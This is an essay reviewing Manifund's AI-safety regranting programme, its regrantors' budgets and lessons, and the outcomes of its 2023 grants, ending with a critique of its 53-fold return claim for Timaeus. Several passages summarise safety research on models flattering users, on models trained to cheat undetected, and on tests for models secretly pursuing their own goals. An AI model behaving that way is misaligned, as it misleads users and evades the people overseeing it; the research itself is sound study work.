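Manifund's open call never closed, so its staff also had to keep reading and processing every proposal that came in, and many seemed weak or unsuitable. By August 2023 they were apologising for slow replies and asking applicants to remind them after a week. The Future Fund had come to a similar conclusion about its own open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications and funded 4% of them. Its staff thought they could produce more than twice as much value per hour in other ways.

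Chen and Weinberg also found that regrantors preferred to fund projects they had initiated. Their figures don't fit this very well, since regrantors initiated only 16 of the year's 54 grants. But Chen and Weinberg don't define "initiated", and Becker also guessed that regrantors first came across most of the funded projects outside the site.

### Joel Becker's second thoughts

Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* gives the fullest account of holding a small budget. He made eight grants worth about $51,000. Before starting, he expected his advantage to be an unusually large professional network, because he had once run a selective fellowship and thought he was good at choosing people.

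The network helped much less than he expected. Only one grant came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and only one depended on something he would have known anyway. He suspected he had met too few people in person that year, and that contacts didn't bring him ideas for new organisations because those would need more than $50,000. Most people also weren't looking for things to fund.

This weakens the argument from private knowledge, at least for someone whose day job doesn't produce leads. But Becker still found funding gaps. Three of his grantees asked for funding only because of him, and he was the first donor to nearly all of the projects he funded. He sometimes gave a small amount early to show interest, partly so that funders would stop waiting for each other.

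He was more enthusiastic about how regranting had changed his judgement. When he gave to well-known charities, he could treat choosing where to donate as a hobby. As a regranter, he felt responsible for whether a project happened, didn't want to look foolish in front of his peers, and couldn't rely on someone else having already approved the projects. He planned to replace his regular donations with larger, less frequent ones that he had thought about more. The work took him perhaps 59 hours, not counting extra time he spent because he enjoyed it.

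Becker worried about giving individual regrantors much more money. One person hears about a limited number of projects, so their first few grants may be unusually good and the later ones less so. Chen replied that most small regrantors could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year well. Chen added that many had said in writing they would give more if they could, and that Manifund could always add more regrantors. Abramovitch said he could easily give away more than $500,000 a year. He argued that larger budgets would let regrantors fund a project completely instead of giving $1,000 or $2,000 and hoping others would contribute.

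Becker agreed that he could give away about $1 million part time. But his best grant by far was $7,200 to Robert Long for research on AI consciousness, and he had wanted to make it from the first day. After roughly the first $10,000, he wrote, donors were betting on his taste rather than his private information.

He was also sceptical that other regrantors had found enough good grants to justify the budgets Chen suggested. He said more than 30% of Manifund's funding had gone to MATS, Apollo and the Long-Term Future Fund, and he didn't think any of them especially needed regranting. His figure is plausible, since MATS and Apollo alone received about a quarter of the year's total. One commenter attributed the grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to Open Philanthropy matching donations to it. Becker accepted that explanation, though it doesn't explain the grants to MATS and Apollo.

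Becker's argument is stronger. Chen and Abramovitch showed that regrantors could spend more, but not that the extra grants would be as good as the first ones. Chen's suggestion of adding more people is still a good answer, because each new person brings their own best few ideas.

### More people and smaller grants

Manifund's later programmes moved in that direction. Little public information is available about the 2024 budgets, but Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program*, a secondary source, puts the individual budgets at about $1.575 million in total.

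In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Manifund's Jesse Richardson listed three grants as poor fits for the programme: $200,000 from Aschenbrenner to the forecasting group Epoch AI, $100,000 from Gleave to the policy group SaferAI, and $250,000 from Hendrycks to a publication run by his own organisation. Hendrycks objected to the inclusion of his grant because the publication had existed for only a couple of weeks. Chen noticed that grants like these tended to be large and to go from a single, extremely busy regrantor to an established organisation. He added that none of this made a grant bad, and that famous regrantors helped Manifund raise money.

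For 2025, Manifund raised $2.25 million and announced ten regrantors with at least $100,000 each. It wanted people with good taste, about five hours a month to spare and, in most cases, no other easy way to direct money. It encouraged quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to projects that larger funders hadn't noticed. Citing one of Hubinger's grants as an example, Manifund said it was more excited about funding the people he mentored at MATS than about funding MATS itself. This preference resembles Becker's complaint and the Future Fund rule that Manifund had left out.

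Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every regrant. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regrantors made 146 grants and gave away $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. Only about $100,000 of that was granted in May and June 2026, so they didn't leave the spending to the end. The average grant was about $14,000, compared with about $17,000 in earlier cycles, though four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the money. Activity was still uneven among regrantors, and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made more than 35 of the grants.

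Since 2023, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total.

For 2026, Manifund proposed giving 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start, and more to those who made exciting grants, which would cost at least $2 million. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and another 20 people $50,000 each. It argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants would be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, which makes Becker's worry a reason to have more regrantors. A follow-up, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, named 34 people Manifund would like to recruit, many of whom hadn't yet agreed. With $2 million, Manifund now hoped to give each of them $50,000.

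Manifund also wants employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies, and some can now afford to give away large sums. Manifund tested the idea with a programme of very small grants run by the researcher Leo Gao, who asked for help with the logistics and launched the programme the same day, according to *Find funding fast*. People with at least $50,000 to give can fund their whole budget. Manifund handles the contracts and payments, and can pass the money to people and projects that aren't registered charities. This may bring in a lot of money, but a regrantor who supplies the whole budget is effectively an ordinary donor using Manifund for the paperwork.

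## What became of the 2023 grants

Chen and Weinberg judged the quality of the 2023 grants to be high, but they relied mainly on their trust in the regrantors and called grant quality one of the hardest things to evaluate. By 2026, several projects had published results and a few had grown into sizeable organisations.

Much of the evidence comes from a list of successes that Manifund published in 2026 to raise money for more regranting. Its staff asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the past regrants in hindsight, and used six of Claude's top eight. The list helps trace individual grants, but Manifund had an interest in making them look good.

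### Small grants to people at an early stage

In October 2023, Joel Becker gave Robert Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral concern. Becker thought it preposterous that Long, already an expert on the subject, was unsure whether to ask for a desk and access to models to work on it. The money let Long do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and ran the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a frontier model, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The grant reached Long as he was deciding what to do next, though he might have founded Eleos anyway.

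Austin Chen gave Neuronpedia its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. It began as a game and became free software for studying the inner workings of AI models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it. Chen deserves credit for finding the project early, though it succeeded with a different plan from the one he funded.

Marcus Abramovitch gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had done independent research for six months, to fund another six. According to the Manifund review, Bloom maintained a leading software package in his field and had a strong recommendation from Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher in the same field. Bloom later released SAE Lens, another widely used tool, and worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The grant turned out well, but Bloom might have found the money elsewhere, given his record at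 the time. One private donor gave him another $25,000.

The newsletter ChinaTalk received about $37,000 from Becker and Evan Hubinger in 2023 and 2024, slightly more than its yearly budget of $35,000. Becker thought that philanthropists avoided China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics, and that advertisers were nervous too. Manifund was ChinaTalk's first outside funder, and the money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, spend less time on paid consulting. By Richardson's count in 2025, ChinaTalk had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. It also covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it. ChinaTalk already had a large audience, so some of that growth would probably have happened without the grant.

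Manifund's money mattered least at Apollo Research, which would almost certainly have existed without it. Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch gave $335,000 between August and December 2023, roughly a seventh of Apollo's early money, after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $2 million. Apollo has since grown from eight people to about forty, built early tests for AI models that secretly pursue their own goals, and checked models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund admits that this grant is less exciting than the others because it came later.

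### The largest grant

The list leaves out the biggest grant of 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner's $400,000 for research that Ethan Perez of Anthropic was supervising outside the company. Perez described the plans in Manifund's *4 different projects*. Eleven full-time researchers, eight of them from MATS, needed money for computing. One project looked for flaws that models pick up from human ratings, such as flattery. Another tested whether debates between models help people judge answers. The third tried to make a model's written reasoning match how it reaches an answer, and the last tried to create models that learn to cheat undetected, so that researchers could study them.

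Aschenbrenner gave the first $200,000 within days of hearing that Perez was badly short of computing credits. He respected Perez and thought much of the benefit might come from training junior researchers. In October, Perez reported that two papers were ready and that he had about six weeks of funding left, so Aschenbrenner gave his other $200,000.

Perez's page has no closing report, but most of the work can be traced through papers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, partly because of the ratings used to train them. The model that scored answers for Claude 2 rated a flattering reply higher than a plain correction of the user's mistake 95% of the time.

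The debate project led to the paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two AI models read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. For AI judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Judges were also more accurate with debate than when a single model argued for one answer. The judges were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the story, but a future AI system might know more than its supervisors in other ways too.

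The reasoning project probably became *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). The cheating project is harder to connect to a publication. The grant also helped pay for a paper outside the original four projects, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), which used models that link images and text to reward other AI systems during training.

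This looks like a good result for $400,000, though Manifund's contribution is hard to separate from that of other funders. Only the last of these papers names Manifund in its acknowledgements, and it also lists several other funders. Khan and colleagues thank FAR AI, which administered the Manifund grant, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and MATS. Sharma and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy and OpenAI for computing. Manifund doesn't explain why it left the grant out. It may have done so because its favourite successes are people and groups who later grew or raised a lot of money, and good papers don't fit that pattern.

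### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

In mid-2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues proposed spending six months on "developmental interpretability", which aims to understand a neural network by watching how structure forms inside it during training, particularly at sudden changes called phase transitions. They reported no other funding in their Manifund proposal, though they had applied to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hubinger gave $100,000, and Ryan Kidd, Weinberg and Abramovitch brought the total to about $143,000.

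The team, which launched as Timaeus that October, did much of what it had promised. Its first two goals were to study phase transitions in a very simple model and then in the parts of language models that continue repeated patterns, and its closing report on Manifund cites finished papers for both. It is not yet known whether this work will make advanced AI safer.

Timaeus grew quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later in 2023, and Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth $1,557,000 in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). In June 2026, Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus and researchers from UK AISI's alignment team were forming a nonprofit called Sequent. The nonprofit soon changed its name to Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

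Manifund (2026) argues that this one grant repaid all its regranting. It asks what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. Timaeus gets credit for 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. Manifund's $143,000, multiplied by 53, is worth $7.6 million.

Manifund had given out $5.2 million through regranting by then, so on this reckoning Timaeus alone more than covered the cost.

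### Testing the figure

A large grant shows that a funder has high hopes for an organisation, not that the organisation has done any good yet. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". Grant sizes also depend on what the work costs and how much the funder has to spend. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it made most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks in this calendar year. Some of the 53-fold rise therefore comes from a change in funding across the field, which Timaeus had little to do with.

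The 20% share is a plausible guess. Four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus, so 20% is low by headcount. But Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from UK AISI, and Resolution's research directors will report to him. The right share depends on how much less Irving would have raised without Timaeus, which nobody outside the negotiations is likely to know. Manifund's claim breaks even at a share of about 14%.

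Part of the $160 million grant is also uncertain, because Resolution says $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the other $108 million, Manifund's stake is worth about $5.15 million, just under the $5.2 million it had given out.

A bigger problem is dilution. Manifund assumes that donors bought an equal share of the organisation each year, so it uses growth in yearly fundraising to measure growth in the organisation's value. But when a company sells new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it.

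If each year's donors bought 20%, new shares would cut the 2023 donors' combined stake from 20% to 16% in 2024, 12.8% in 2025 and about 10.2% in 2026. That is 51% of their original stake, so Manifund's $7.6 million would become $3.9 million. With dilution included, the claim holds only if donors bought less than about 12% each year.

| Assumptions | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6 million |
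| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $3.8 million |
| Only the $108 million counts | $5.15 million |
| Donors buy 20% a year, with dilution | $3.9 million |
| Only the $108 million counts, with the same dilution | $2.6 million |

Assuming equal shares may also be too generous for 2026. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and a sole investor might demand much more than 20%. If it took half and the earlier donors still bought 20% a year, Manifund's stake would be worth only about $1 million.

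Manifund treats all the money Timaeus raised in 2023 as a single funding round, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund gets the same 53-fold return on its $455,000, worth about $24 million. But Manifund's regrantors committed their money first, when the team had no other funding. In a real start-up, they would probably have paid a lower price for their shares and earned a higher return.

The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without Manifund. An investor earns the same profit whether or not somebody else was waiting to buy the shares, but a donor who funds something that another donor was about to fund mostly saves that donor money.

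### What the early money changed

Richardson reviewed Manifund's regrants in 2025 and called his review low-confidence. He thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding without Manifund, though this wasn't guaranteed. He believed Manifund got Timaeus started several months sooner and made its finances more secure.

The dates support him. When it launched, Timaeus was relying on the Manifund grant and looking for another $500,000. Hoogland has said that the grant let the team start months earlier, and that he was "pretty sure" it helped with later fundraising because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. Manifund (2025) also thought that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd had probably helped with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hoogland has good reason to be kind to an early backer, but his account is plausible. Hubinger, though, was close to the project.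 He had mentored Hoogland and was advising Timaeus by October.

Manifund argues that a few months can matter a lot. It cites the forecast AI 2040, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. This is a reason to value speed in general, but starting a project three months earlier in 2023 doesn't necessarily put the whole field three months ahead later. Some of that time would be lost if the work had to wait for something else.

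Manifund's later support for Timaeus mattered less. Timaeus reports in its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* that it asked for $670,000 in a second proposal and received $80,680. It didn't attempt all four of the projects it had planned, and other funders paid for most of its work.

A reader of the Manifund post on the EA Forum suggested a simpler way to reward early donors. If a small funder gives $50,000 and a large one later gives $500,000, the large funder could use part of its grant to pay the small one back. That would remove one cause of funder chicken, because a small funder would no longer lose by going first. With Timaeus, Manifund would have got back $143,000 to spend on new projects, and nobody would have had to decide how to divide the credit for Resolution.

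### The grants missing from the lists

Richardson thought three of the grants were poor fits for regranting, each for a different reason. One went to Epoch AI for a new AI benchmark. He objected that there was little public information about the grant, that large funders already supported Epoch, and that the benchmark might help companies build more capable AI. Aschenbrenner had already answered part of this in his note on Manifund, where he wrote that Epoch's other funding didn't cover the benchmark and that credible tests would help policymakers.

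Hendrycks made a grant to his own organisation's publication. Richardson pointed out that a donor who wanted to support the Center for AI Safety could give to it directly. Hendrycks suggested his earlier grant for WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as a better example because it had had more time to show results. Manifund later listed WMDP among its successes.

Richardson worried that SaferAI's leaders were inexperienced given how fast it was growing. Gleave still supported the grant. He said SaferAI was one of very few policy groups with any influence in the EU and couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which is a strong reason for someone else to fund it.

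Richardson liked the $9,000 grant that Neel Nanda and Kidd made towards a 2024 survey of AI safety research, but he also acknowledged its weaknesses. Open Philanthropy then gave the survey $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. The survey got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's, a planned version for policymakers never appeared, and Nanda was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson was.

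However, all three poor fits date from after 2023. Neither Richardson's review nor Manifund's list identifies a first-year grant that went badly, though some almost certainly did, since the programme backs unproven people.

The successes Manifund lists don't show how good its grants were on average. The list covers seven projects and about $740,000, including WMDP, which it funded in January 2024. Manifund's regrantors had backed 201 projects with $5.1 million by mid-2026, so the list leaves out 194 projects and about 85% of the money. The list would be the same whether those 194 mostly did well, achieved nothing or caused some harm. Even a funder that chooses badly will have a few successes among 201 projects.

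Manifund answers that giving depends on rare, very large successes. If one grant did more good than the whole programme cost, the average would be high even if every other grant achieved nothing, provided few did harm. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the value of Timaeus, which falls below the programme's cost under several reasonable assumptions.

Outside reviewers could learn more by picking 20 or 30 of the 201 projects at random and asking what each one achieved and what would have happened without the money. Manifund has already published most of what they would need to start, including the size of every grant and many of the regrantors' reasons.
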